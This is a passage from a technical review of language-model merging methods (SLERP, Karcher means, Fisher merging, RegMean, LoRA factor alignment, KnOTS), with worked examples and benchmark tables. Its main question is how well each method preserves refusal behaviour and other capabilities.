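| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The linear and SLERP merges refused almost exactly the same share of jailbreaks. This was inevitable because mergekit's SLERP switches to linear averaging when the cosine between the two models' weights exceeds 0.9995. The cosines above 0.99987 compare each fine-tuned model with the base, but the cosine between the two fine-tuned models must also exceed the threshold. Training to grade harm moved the weights at most about a quarter as far as training to refuse did, so even changes in opposite directions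 would have left a cosine of about 0.9998. The switch to linear averaging also hardly affects the result, since at the threshold the SLERP average would be just over 0.01% longer than the linear one.

In a second run, the researchers cut the refusal data to 9,000 examples to match the other dataset. The linear and SLERP merges then had the same reported scores on all three measures, with 58.8% of jailbreaks refused, 10.5% of harm grades correct and 81.9% of harmless prompts answered. Both runs compared two practically identical models, so neither run tests whether a substantially different average would protect refusals better.

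Because the two merges have almost equal weights, differences between their results give a rough idea of the noise in such tests. On harmless prompts they differed by half a percentage point in the first run, so a gap that small between two merging methods needs no geometric explanation. Choudhary and colleagues also searched for the attention heads (units that relate the words of a text to one another) that each model needed for its task. Of the 30 heads that only the harm-grading model had needed, the linear merge still needed 13 and the SLERP merge 20. With weights this similar, SLERP's arc is a less likely cause of the difference than the search, which was partly random and looked for one workable set of heads among possibly many.

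A more practical finding is that the merged models lost much of their ability to grade harm. Every merge in the first run did worse than random guessing among the four levels, which would get 25% right. All four merges would have looked successful if judged by refusals alone. The researchers attribute the loss to the size of the changes, since the refusal task vector was four to five times as long in every layer. The second run, which reduced this imbalance, supports their explanation only in part. The linear, SLERP and TIES merges still got at most 10.5% of the grades right. DARE-TIES recovered to 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%.

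Applying SLERP to the task vectors would have made a real difference. The raw formula would have given each task vector a coefficient of 0.703. Scaling the task vectors to equal length first and restoring their average length afterward would have given coefficients of about 0.44 for the refusal model and 1.76 for the harm-grading model, assuming the refusal model's task vector was four times as long as the other. That might have preserved the harm grades, but it would have done so by changing the proportions of the merge.

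### Is SLERP less safe than adding task vectors?

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, report a larger difference. They merged expert models in medicine and finance with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained chat model, to make each expert safer. All these models started from the raw text predictor Llama-3-8B. Their method, MergeAlign, adds the task vectors of the expert and the chat model to this base, each with a coefficient of 1. For comparison, they also merged the full weights of the same models by SLERP.

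They tested the results on two lists of harmful prompts, 659 from a red-teaming dataset and 3,021 from BeaverTails, and used other language models to judge the answers. The table shows the share judged safe.

| Expert and test | Expert alone | SLERP | MergeAlign | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, red team | 29.7% | 92.3% | 98.3% | 6.1 |
| Medicine, BeaverTails | 67.8% | 95.5% | 99.7% | 4.2 |
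| Finance, red team | 53.0% | 92.4% | 97.9% | 5.5 |
| Finance, BeaverTails | 79.7% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 3.5 |

Thakkar and colleagues describe SLERP as worse by about 10%, but these detailed results show gaps of 3.5 to 6 points. Elsewhere in the appendix they give 82.8% for the finance SLERP merge, which matches neither of its scores here and may explain the higher estimate. The gap is still substantial, because measured by ASR, the SLERP merges gave unsafe answers roughly 4 to 14 times as often as the MergeAlign merges. The two methods did about equally well on medical and financial questions.

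They suggest that SLERP causes interference because it changes all the parameters. This is unconvincing, because adding two full task vectors also changes all the parameters. A more obvious difference is the coefficient on each task vector. SLERP on complete weights is nearly a linear average, so with equal shares its coefficient is about 0.5, while MergeAlign's is 1. SLERP therefore keeps only about half of the chat model's task vector, which contains the safety training.

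Another experiment in the appendix fits this explanation. Thakkar and colleagues varied MergeAlign's two coefficients and found that 1, the highest value they tried, worked best and that lower values did worse. Lowering a coefficient leaves the straight-line geometry unchanged, so adding less of each task vector is enough to hurt performance.

The SLERP merges also differed in their proportions. The expert's share rose from 0 in the first layers to 1 in the middle and fell back to 0 at the end, and the chat model supplied the rest. The middle of the network therefore came almost entirely from the expert, with none of the safety training. The medical merge gave 92.3% safe answers with these varying shares, 88.5% with a constant 70% share for the chat model, and 79.4% with a constant 30% share. Changing the proportions alone moved the score by up to 13 points, more than twice the largest gap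 between SLERP and MergeAlign.

The difference in geometry therefore probably has little effect. Even if the chat model and the expert were 20° apart, more than twenty times the angle in the Gemma models, the SLERP midpoint would be only 1.5% longer than the linear one, while the coefficients differ by a factor of two. A linear merge with coefficients of 0.5 and the same layer-by-layer shares would probably score about the same as SLERP, which could be checked by testing one on the same prompts.

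Larger coefficients don't always help either. When Thakkar and colleagues applied MergeAlign to Qwen-2.5 models, the coding expert became safer with little loss of coding ability, but the mathematics expert got worse at both mathematics and safety. When people merge a fine-tuned model back with the safety-trained model it came from, the best method, whether linear averaging, SLERP or another rule, also varies by model.

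### Karcher merges of up to eleven models

The strongest results for spherical averaging come from capability tests. Wang and colleagues merged between 2 and 11 models in equal shares, all related to Qwen2.5-14B and including chat, coding and reasoning models. They scored the merges on five tests of knowledge and reasoning. With five models, their Karcher merge averaged 0.610 out of 1 and the linear merge 0.542.

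They motivate the method with the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures the distance between two models by how much their output probabilities differ. Computing exact Fisher–Rao averages for large language models is infeasible, so they use the spherical procedure described above as a stand-in. They say the procedure can include estimates of Fisher information, but the sphere itself depends only on the weights, not on how they affect the outputs. The result is therefore evidence about averaging on a sphere centred on zero, and only weak evidence about averaging under the Fisher–Rao metric.

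They also argue that a curved average should help more as the models grow in number and differ more from one another, but their full results don't show a steady increase in the benefit.

| Number of models | Linear | Multi-SLERP | Karcher | Karcher minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.575 | 0.597 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.580 | 0.399 | 0.602 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.588 | 0.466 | 0.603 | 0.015 |
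| 5 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.610 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 0.552 | 0.235 | 0.615 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.574 | 0.243 | 0.594 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.574 | 0.243 | 0.597 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 0.575 | 0.249 | 0.593 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.581 | 0.244 | 0.599 | 0.018 |
| 11 | 0.583 | 0.256 | 0.605 | 0.022 |

The Karcher merge scores higher than the linear merge every time, but usually by only about 0.02. The lead is much larger only with five and six models, mainly because the linear merge's score drops there and then recovers. The fifth model may be hard to merge, since the scores of TIES and several other methods collapse when it is added and never recover.

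Multi-SLERP is also a spherical average, but with five models it scores 0.239, while the Karcher merge scores 0.610. Averaging on a sphere therefore doesn't guarantee a good merge, and implementation details probably matter a lot. For each of the linear, Multi-SLERP and TIES methods, the merges of seven and eight models have identical scores on all five tests, which would be surprising if the eighth model had changed the merge.

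The results for two models are the most puzzling. Wang and colleagues state that their Karcher method reduces to SLERP in that case, and the formulas agree, since with equal shares both give the midpoint of the arc. Yet the Karcher merge scored 0.597 and the SLERP merge 0.575, a gap about as large as the usual lead over linear merging. More than half of the gap comes from GPQA-Diamond, a set of only 198 science questions. The same pattern appears in their merges of smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights, where the two methods scored within 0.004 of each other on the three other tests listed but the Karcher merge led by 0.03 to 0.08 on GPQA-Diamond. The cause might be how the programs restore lengths, how they handle nearly parallel weights, or chance.

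The larger leads could still reflect a real loss of length in the linear merges. If five blocks have equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.9, their linear average is about 4% shorter than each block. At a cosine of 0.9998, it is less than 0.02% shorter. Some of the Qwen models had gone through heavy further training, so they may have been much further apart than the Gemma models.

Measurements of the networks' internal signals suggest the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues found that the variance of these signals at layer 16 was 927 in the original Qwen model, 1,112 in the Karcher merge and 173 in the linear merge. They also write that the Karcher merge preserves a larger effective rank, a measure of how many independent directions the signals use, but their table shows the opposite in the middle layers. At layer 16, the effective rank was 245 in the original model, 211 in the Karcher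 merge and 592 in the linear merge, so the Karcher merge was still closer to the original.

If lost length is the problem, one could stretch each block of the linear average back to its original length. When the blocks have equal lengths and every pair is equally far apart, this gives exactly the Karcher merge, by symmetry. When the angles are unequal, the two methods would give somewhat different directions, and any further advantage of averaging along arcs would have to come from that difference. Wang and colleagues compared their method only with the unstretched linear average, so they can't separate the effect of keeping the length from the effect of averaging along arcs. They also didn't measure refusals, and they list safety among the issues their method leaves unresolved.

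### Averaging rotations

Another approach treats fine-tuning as a rotation of the weights. If one model leaves a pair of coordinates unchanged and another rotates them by 90°, the linear average of the two rotation matrices turns every vector by 45° but also shrinks it by almost 30%. Averaging the angles instead turns every vector by 45° without changing its length.

*Orthogonal Model Merging* extends this to large matrices with OrthoMerge. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, and together they form a curved manifold. OrthoMerge converts each model's rotation into an element of a flat space (the Lie algebra), combines the rotations there and converts the result back. For a model fine-tuned in the usual way, it finds the rotation that best explains the change in the weights and combines the remaining changes linearly. Large rotations in many dimensions generally don't commute,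 so this average, unlike SLERP, doesn't reduce to a linear merge with a different coefficient. The reported benefits are less forgetting and steadier performance across tasks, but whether rotations also preserve refusals remains to be tested.

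## Averages weighted by how strongly each weight affects the output

A linear average gives a model the same share of every weight, however much its answers depend on that weight. Fisher merging gives a model a larger share of the weights that most affect its answers. This sounds promising for safety training, since the merged model could stay close to the safety-trained model in the weights that refusals depend on and take more from the other models in the rest. The benchmark results are mildly favourable, but it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the geometry.

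### Fisher information and the KL divergence

Suppose that a single weight w sets how often a model refuses a harmful request:

refusal rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

At w = 0 the model refuses half the time, and lowering w by 0.2 cuts the rate to 45.0%. At w = 4 it refuses 98.2% of the time, and lowering w by 0.2 only cuts the rate to 97.8%. Fisher information measures this kind of sensitivity. For one weight, it is

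F = average of (slope of ln p(y | x) with respect to the weight)²

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The average runs over a chosen set of prompts and, for each prompt, over the answers that the model itself would give. In the example, F equals the refusal rate times the compliance rate, which is 0.25 at w = 0 and 0.018 at w = 4.

When there are many weights, F is a matrix with one row and one column for each. Each diagonal entry measures how sensitive the output is to one weight, and the other entries describe how changes to two weights reinforce or offset each other. The full matrix for a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 quintillion entries, so people usually compute only the diagonal.

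Fisher information is closely related to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

The divergence is zero if p and q are the same and positive otherwise. If δ is a small change to the weights, then

KL(model before ‖ model after) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

δᵀFδ is the sum, over every pair of weights, of the product of their two changes and the matching entry of F. If F is diagonal, this is the sum of F × (change)² over all the weights. The estimate has no first-order term because the divergence has its minimum at δ = 0. In the example, moving w from 0 to 0.2 gives an estimate of ½ × 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.005, and the exact divergence is 0.00499.

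The Fisher–Rao metric defines the squared length of a tiny step δ in the weights as δᵀFδ. Under this metric, two neighbouring models are close if they give similar answers, even if their weights differ a lot.

### From the Fisher–Rao distance to Fisher merging

Finding an exact Fisher–Rao average would require knowing F along the possible paths between the models, not just at the models themselves. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging on a sphere instead. Fisher merging, which Michael Matena and Colin Raffel introduced in 2022, needs F only at each fine-tuned model. They justified it with a probabilistic argument, but da Silva and colleagues show that it also follows from a Fréchet mean if one accepts an approximation:

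1. Replace each fine-tuned model θᵢ with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution qᵢ over the weights, centred on θᵢ. Its covariance matrix, which describes its spread, is the inverse of Fᵢ, so it is narrow in the directions to which the model's answers are sensitive.
2. Look for the Gaussian q, with centre θ, that minimises ½ × Σ d(q, qᵢ)². Here d is the Fisher–Rao distance between Gaussians.
3. This distance has no general formula, so take a detour through a Gaussian that has the centre of q and the covariance of qᵢ. A detour can't be shorter than the direct route, and (a + b)² is never more than 2a² + 2b². Therefore

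   d(q, qᵢ)² ≤ 2 (θ − θᵢ)ᵀFᵢ(θ − θᵢ) + 2 × (distance between the covariances)²

4. Drop the covariance term, which does not depend on θ, and minimise the rest. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ Fᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0, so

   θ = (Σ Fᵢ)⁻¹ × Σ Fᵢθᵢ

With diagonal matrices, the last line is a separate weighted average for each weight, in which each model's value counts in proportion to its Fisher information.

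Dropping the covariance term does not change the best θ. The bound in step 3 might, because the θ that minimises an upper bound on the distances may not minimise the distances themselves. The distances are also between Gaussians over weights, not between the models' answers. An exact Fisher–Rao average might therefore do well even if Fisher merging does badly.

### When Fisher merging differs from a linear average

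If all n models have the same Fisher matrix F, it cancels out:

θ = (nF)⁻¹ × F × Σ θᵢ = (1/n) × Σ θᵢ

Under any fixed metric, the average of the models is the linear average. *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* (2024) derives plain averaging from the narrower assumption that every model's curvature matrix is the identity. Fisher merging can therefore differ from linear averaging only where the models' Fisher matrices differ. An exact Fisher–Rao average could also differ because the metric varies along the path between models.

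A difference in overall scale between the Fisher matrices only changes the proportions of the merge. If model A's Fisher matrix is exactly three times model B's, Fisher merging gives the same result as a linear merge with 75% of A and 25% of B. The scale can depend on factors such as the model's confidence and the length of its answers, so an accidental change in proportions seems quite likely. Rescaling the matrices to the same total before merging would largely prevent this.

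### The choice of data for the Fisher matrix

Fisher information also depends on the prompts used to compute it. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) explains that similar tasks produce similar Fisher matrices, while tasks that need very different updates tend to have different sensitive directions. A Fisher matrix computed on mathematics problems may therefore give little weight to the directions that matter for refusals.

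In an example with made-up numbers, one weight controls refusal and equals 1 in a safety-trained model and 0 in a mathematics expert. The alignment loss is ½ × 9 × (1 − merged value)², where 9 is the safety-trained model's sensitivity on harmful prompts.

| Source of the Fisher weights | Safety-trained model | Mathematics expert | Merged value | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
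| None (equal weights) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| Mathematics prompts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.645 |

Fisher merging is much safer than the linear average with one set of prompts and much less safe with the other. The models and the formula are the same in both cases, but the safety loss is 81 times as high with the mathematics prompts. The choice of data can thus matter more than the choice between Fisher merging and linear averaging. The safer merge does worse on mathematics, however. If the expert's sensitivity on mathematics is 0.9, its loss on that task is 0.36 when the merged value is 0.9 and 0.0045 when it is 0.1.

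A common approach is to measure each model on data from its own task. In the illustration, this gives Fisher weights of 9 and 0.9. The merged value is then 0.91, which preserves most of the refusal weight. But someone merging downloaded models may not have the data used for safety training. If they measure every model on general chat or on the expert's task instead, the merge could easily weaken refusals more than a plain average would.

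### How well the quadratic estimate predicts lost alignment

The loss in the illustration is a one-weight version of a formula that researchers have tested on a language model. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, estimate the damage from changing an aligned model's weights by δ as

alignment loss ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher matrix for data that represent the aligned behaviour. In experiments with LLaMA-3-8B on 30 tasks, they report an R² of 0.991 between predicted and actual degradation, meaning that the predictions accounted for 99.1% of the variation. They also use the formula to define a region of acceptable updates. The region is an ellipsoid, wide in directions where alignment tolerates change and narrow where it doesn't. AlignMerge, which a later section describes, applies Fisher information to merging in a similar spirit.

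This is a very good fit, but it may not carry over to Fisher merging. Batra and colleagues studied models that adapt to a series of tasks, and a merge may lie further from the safety-trained model than their adapted models did. A few tasks with very large losses can also produce a high R² even if the predictions for the other tasks are poor. Fisher merging normally uses the diagonal approximation, for which they report an R² of only 0.887 compared with the full matrix.

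*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* derives the same formula and sets out its assumptions. The original model must already give exactly the intended answers, and the change must be small, because the formula's error grows with the cube of the change's size. If the original model does not fully match the intended behaviour, a first-order term can appear, and some changes might make the model safer. The derivation also helps explain why random noise did little harm in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The expected loss from a random step depends on the average sensitivity over all directions, which is tiny if only a few directions matter.

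The small-change condition is a problem for a model that refuses almost every harmful request. The earlier refusal-rate formula provides an example, with w = 4 for the safety-trained model and w = 0 for the expert. Because the formula has only one weight, we can also compute the exact Fisher–Rao average.

| Average | w | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2.00 | 88.1% |
| Exact Fisher–Rao | 1.40 | 80.3% |
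| Fisher merging | 0.26 | 56.6% |

Fisher merging gives the safety-trained model a share of less than 7%, because that model refuses so consistently that a small change to w hardly affects its refusals. A large change affects them more than the quadratic formula predicts. For the move from 4 to 0.26, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.12, while the exact value is 0.48. Most of Fisher merging's shortfall against the linear average here comes from the quadratic approximation, since the exact Fisher–Rao average does much better.

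*Cost-Free Personalization via Information-Geometric Projection in Bayesian Federated Learning* (2025) presents a related method that reduces the influence of models with low curvature, on the grounds that their weights are more uncertain. This makes sense when low curvature means that the weights don't matter. In the refusal example, however, curvature is low because the model already refuses nearly everything. Borderline prompts, which the safety-trained model refuses less consistently, might give a more useful Fisher estimate than blatantly harmful ones, though this would need testing.

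Some evidence suggests that real merges can involve changes too large for simple approximations. Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, studied merges of a base model with a model that reasons at length and found that the outputs systematically failed to change in proportion to the merge coefficient.

### Curvature-aware merging within a subspace

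Lu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging on Loss Landscape*, blame the diagonal approximation for much of Fisher merging's poor performance. With diagonal matrices, the merge can only adjust each model's share one weight at a time. A full matrix would also account for combinations of weights, but it is far too large to compute. Their method, Epistemic Merging, computes a Fréchet mean within a subspace, which is a limited set of directions taken from the task vectors:

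1. In each layer, find the k strongest directions in each task vector, using a standard matrix factorisation (the singular value decomposition), and adjust them so that they are at right angles. Eight models with k = 32 give 256 directions per layer.
2. Estimate the curvature of each model's loss from squared gradients on its own training data, and express it in terms of these directions. The result is a 256 by 256 matrix that includes interactions between directions.
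3. Average the task vectors with the Fisher merging formula, using these smaller matrices.
4. Multiply the result by the number of models and by a tuned factor α, because the average alone makes the combined change too small.

Near its own minimum, each model's loss is roughly a constant plus half the squared distance from that minimum, with the curvature matrix as the metric. As long as this quadratic approximation holds, minimising the total loss over all the tasks is the same as finding a Fréchet mean.

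Lu and colleagues also derive how much the curvature should help. The reduction in the total squared distance, compared with a linear average in the same subspace, is

cᵀH⁻¹c

where H is the average curvature matrix. The vector c measures whether the models with unusual curvature are also the ones with unusual task vectors. The reduction is zero if all the models have the same curvature, as the earlier cancellation would suggest. In the refusal illustration with Fisher weights of 9 and 1, it is 0.8, since moving from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the average of the two weighted squared distances from 1.25 to 0.45.

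Researchers tested Epistemic Merging on three sizes of the image model CLIP. For each size, they merged eight versions, each fine-tuned to classify a different kind of picture, and measured average accuracy over the eight tasks. TSV-M, an earlier method, uses the same directions as Epistemic Merging but ignores curvature.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 65.3% | 71.0% | 79.1% |
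| Fisher merging | 53.9% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| TSV-M | 82.2% | 86.5% | 90.6% |
| Epistemic Merging | 83.3% | 87.0% | 90.6% |
| Eight separate fine-tuned models | 90.9% | 92.9% | 94.3% |

Ordinary Fisher merging did 7 to 11 points worse than linear averaging. The gap between the two methods' worst tasks was even larger. On the smallest model, Fisher merging had 33.8% accuracy on its worst task, while linear averaging had 50.6% on its own. This would be a serious problem if refusal were the task that Fisher merging did worst on.

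Epistemic Merging looks far better than linear averaging, mostly for reasons other than curvature. It beat TSV-M by 1.1 points on the smallest model, 0.5 on the next and 0.06 on the largest. Lu and colleagues suggest that the gain shrinks because TSV-M is already close to the accuracy of the separate models. The formula predicted the largest benefit for the largest model, where the actual gain was smallest, so it seems a poor guide for comparing base models.

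The factor α, which sets the size of the combined change, had a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.7 increased TSV-M's accuracy on the smallest model from 63.0% to 82.2%. TSV-M was ahead on all three models at α = 0.7, but Epistemic Merging was ahead on all three at α = 1.0. The figures in the table use the best α for each method. For Epistemic Merging that was always 1.0, the highest value tried, so a larger value might have done better.

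When Lu and colleagues estimated curvature from only 0.5% of the training data, accuracy stayed within about 0.7 points of the full-data result. If this also holds for language models, a fairly small set of harmful prompts might be enough to build the metric, and choosing the right prompts would be the harder part. They tested only image classification, so their results don't show whether the method preserves refusals.

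### Safety scores in MergeBench

*MergeBench*, a benchmark by He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), compares the safety of Fisher merging and linear averaging in language models. They fine-tuned each of eight Llama and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, separately for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, then merged the five resulting versions of each model. For Fisher merging, they sampled 1,000 examples from the original training data. Three of the four safety tests measure how often the merged model refuses harmful requests or jailbreaks. The fourth, XSTest, checks for exaggerated caution.

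The benchmark also includes RegMean, another average weighted by sensitivity, which is designed to keep each layer's output close to what the fine-tuned models would produce. Its formula is that of Fisher merging with F replaced by XᵀX, where X is the matrix of the layer's inputs on sample data. RegMean therefore accounts for interactions between weights, which diagonal Fisher merging leaves out, but it considers only the effect on each layer's output, not on the model's final answer.

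Higher scores are better in every column, and "IT" and "Instruct" mark base models that had already learned to follow instructions.

| Base model | Safety, linear | Safety, Fisher | Safety, RegMean | Maths, linear | Maths, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 52.4 | 58.8 | 56.8 | 25.2 | 30.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 81.3 | 76.8 | 83.6 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.2 | 35.4 | 71.7 | 16.2 | 26.6 |
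| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 84.6 | 85.3 | 87.5 | 53.9 | 49.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.6 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 60.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 73.1 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.0 | 76.0 | 67.8 | 50.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.4 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 64.4 | 52.3 |

Fisher merging had the higher safety score on six of the eight base models, with a mean of 71.9 against 68.6 for the linear average. This is weak evidence of a real advantage, because a fair coin would land heads at least six times out of eight about 14% of the time, and He and colleagues did not repeat the runs to measure the noise.

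A change in proportions could explain much of the difference. On the four larger models, Fisher merging gained an average of 6.9 points on safety but lost 8.8 on mathematics. A linear merge with more of the safety model and less of the mathematics model might have had a similar effect. Just making the combined change larger or smaller probably wouldn't have, since adding the task vectors with a tuned coefficient gave a mean safety score of 67.7, slightly below the linear average.

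Some of the gains may also come from general damage to the models, since a damaged model might refuse more requests without being any better at recognising harmful ones. He and colleagues also tested the merged models on general knowledge, reading, translation and other tasks outside the five areas. Fisher merging had its largest safety gain on Gemma-2-9B, but there it kept only 59.7% of the base model's performance on these tasks, compared with 79.5% for the linear average. Separate XSTest results would help to check whether damage explains the gain.

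The evidence for RegMean is stronger. Its safety score was higher than the linear average's on seven of the eight base models, and its mean of 76.8 was the best of the nine methods in the benchmark. Half of its improvement over the linear average came from one base model, Llama-3.2-3B, but the average gain on the other seven was still almost 5 points. However, He and colleagues tuned how much to shrink the off-diagonal entries of RegMean's matrices, and found that this had a dramatic effect on performance. This gave RegMean an advantage, because the linear average had no setting to tune.

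Across all five areas, linear averaging kept 83.1% of the separate models' performance, Fisher merging kept 83.0%, and RegMean kept 86.9%. He and colleagues recommend trying linear averaging first because it needs no data or tuning. RegMean is one of the two methods they suggest when the original training data are available. Fisher merging needs about as much memory as full fine-tuning, so it is hard to justify for such an uncertain safety gain.

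## Averages that account for different weights computing the same function

Fisher merging changes how much each weight counts in the average, but it still treats a model as a single point in weight space. That point is partly arbitrary, because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. An average that depends on the arbitrary part can produce a merged model that behaves like none of the originals.

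### One function, many settings

Da Silva and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has only two weights:

f(x) = θ₁ × θ₂ × x

The settings (1, 4), (4, 1) and (−1, −4) all compute 4x. Multiplying one weight by any nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number never changes the function, so this change is a symmetry of the network. An average of two models that both compute 4x should also compute 4x, but the linear average of their weights often doesn't.

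| Models | What they compute | Linear average of the weights | What it computes | Symmetry-aware mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 4x and 4x | (2.5, 2.5) | 6.25x | 4x |
| (1, 4) and (−1, −4) | 4x and 4x | (0, 0) | 0 | 4x |
| (1, 4) and (10, 1) | 4x and 10x | (5.5, 2.5) | 13.75x | 7x |

In the last row, the linear average computes a steeper function than either original. Diagonal Fisher merging has the same weakness, giving 1.38x for the first pair and zero for the second.

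### Orbits, quotient spaces and alignment

The orbit of a model is the set of settings that the symmetries can turn it into. For a model that computes 4x, the orbit is the curve θ₁θ₂ = 4. A quotient space has one point for each orbit, so (1, 4) and (4, 1) are the same point in it. The circle from the section on distance is a simpler example.

The distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between a point on one and a point on the other. This only works if rescaling two models in the same way leaves the distance between them unchanged. Ordinary distance fails that test. The settings (1000, 0.004) and (1000, 0.010) almost touch, although one computes 4x and the other 10x. Da Silva and colleagues instead define the squared length of a tiny step as

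θ₂² × (change in θ₁)² + θ₁² × (change in θ₂)²

Under this metric, the distance between two orbits is proportional to the difference between their products θ₁θ₂, as long as the products have the same sign. The Fréchet mean therefore averages the products, which gives 7x for models that compute 4x and 10x.

Larger networks usually have no such shortcut, so we have to align the models first by moving each one along its orbit to the setting closest to the others. In the example, we keep (1, 4) and rescale (10, 1) to (1.58, 6.32), which still computes 10x but has the same ratio between its weights as (1, 4). The linear average of the aligned weights computes 6.66x, and the midpoint of the geodesic between them computes exactly 7x. The unaligned average computed 13.75x, so most of the improvement comes from alignment.

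### When a shared base is enough

Real networks have symmetries of this kind. Reordering a layer's hidden units doesn't change the network's output if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. In networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative signals with zero, tripling the weights into a unit and dividing the weights out of it by three also leaves the output unchanged, as Gong and Xu (2026) show in *TwistedMerge*. The attention heads of transformers, the networks behind most language models, have continuous symmetries too, which Wang and Wang (2026) study in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*.

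These symmetries probably do little harm when the models are full fine-tunes that stay near one base. For models a and b in the two-weight network,

product of the averaged weights − average of the products = −¼ × (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂)

Averaging (1, 4) and (4, 1) gives weights whose product is 6.25 rather than 4, a gap of 2.25. Suppose instead that both models start from (2, 2) and that fine-tuning moves each weight by at most 0.002, a typical limit according to Yu and colleagues. The gap is then at most 0.000004, whereas fine-tuning can change the product by 0.008. A language model has many more layers, so this is only a rough guide, but it is consistent with the success of plain averaging among models that share a base.

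Gong and Xu add that a task vector only makes sense if the base and the fine-tuned model use the same coordinates. A shared base normally ensures this. Models trained separately from scratch don't share coordinates, and a model whose owner has deliberately rewritten its weights no longer shares them with its base. Da Silva and colleagues cite work by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) in which merging models after such a rewrite made performance collapse.

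### Averaging the factors or the products of LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters are more exposed. In the product BA that an adapter stores, A reduces the layer's input to r numbers and B turns those r numbers into a change in the output. The number r is the adapter's rank. For any invertible r by r matrix Q,

(BQ) × (Q⁻¹A) = BA

Each update therefore has infinitely many equivalent pairs of factors. When r is 1, Q is a single number and we are back at the θ₁θ₂ example. The error from averaging the factors separately also has the same form as before:

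average B × average A − average of the products = −¼ × (B₁ − B₂) × (A₁ − A₂)

Training usually starts with random values in A and zeros in B (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025, *LoRI*), so adapters trained separately tend to have unrelated A matrices. The averaging error can then be as large as the updates themselves, even if the updates are tiny compared with the base model's weights. The error disappears if both adapters keep the same fixed A.

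Training doesn't determine the choice of coordinates either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, derive a measure of the imbalance between the two factors that stays constant in an idealised form of training with continuous steps. The trained factors therefore still depend on their random starting values.

Gong and Xu tested how much this matters with five groups of eight small adapters for an image classifier. They rewrote the adapters in equivalent coordinates 300 times, which left each adapter's predictions unchanged. When they averaged the factors, the rewriting changed the merged update by roughly three times the update's own size. When they aligned the factors first or worked with the products, the merged update stayed the same. Merging the products was also about 5 percentage points more accurate than merging the aligned factors.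 The rewritings were artificial, and ordinary training may produce milder mismatches.

Averaging the products avoids the problem because BA is the same whatever Q is. Placing the B matrices side by side and stacking the A matrices gives the same merged update without multiplying the factors out, provided each adapter's averaging weight is applied to only one of its two matrices. The drawback is that the merged update can have a higher rank, so four adapters of rank 32 can produce an update of rank 128. This doesn't matter if one adds the update to the base model's weights. Getting back to a single adapter of the original rank typically requires cutting the merged update down, as *Compress then Merge* (2026) points out. This usually means discarding the update's weakest directions.

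Aligning the factors may give a similar result with fewer computational resources. In *The GL(r) Gauge Symmetry of LoRA*, Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues put each adapter's factors into a standard form before averaging them. They report that on LLaMA-3-8B this matched adding the full updates, using a fraction of the resources, and did significantly better than averaging the raw factors.

### KnOTS

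Rules that trim individual entries, such as TIES, depend on coordinates even when one applies them to the products. KnOTS, which Stoica, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots*, looks for better coordinates in which to trim. They had found that LoRA adapters for different tasks process the same inputs much less similarly than full fine-tunes do. For each layer, KnOTS places the adapters' updates side by side and factorises the resulting matrix:

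[ΔW₁, ΔW₂, …] = UΣ × [V₁ᵀ, V₂ᵀ, …]

KnOTS factors each update ΔWᵢ, the product BA of adapter i, into a shared UΣ and a separate Vᵢ. U contains output directions that all the adapters share, Σ contains their strengths, and Vᵢ describes how adapter i uses them. KnOTS then merges the Vᵢ matrices with TIES or another rule and multiplies the result by UΣ. A plain weighted sum gives the same result with or without KnOTS, because UΣ is a common factor.

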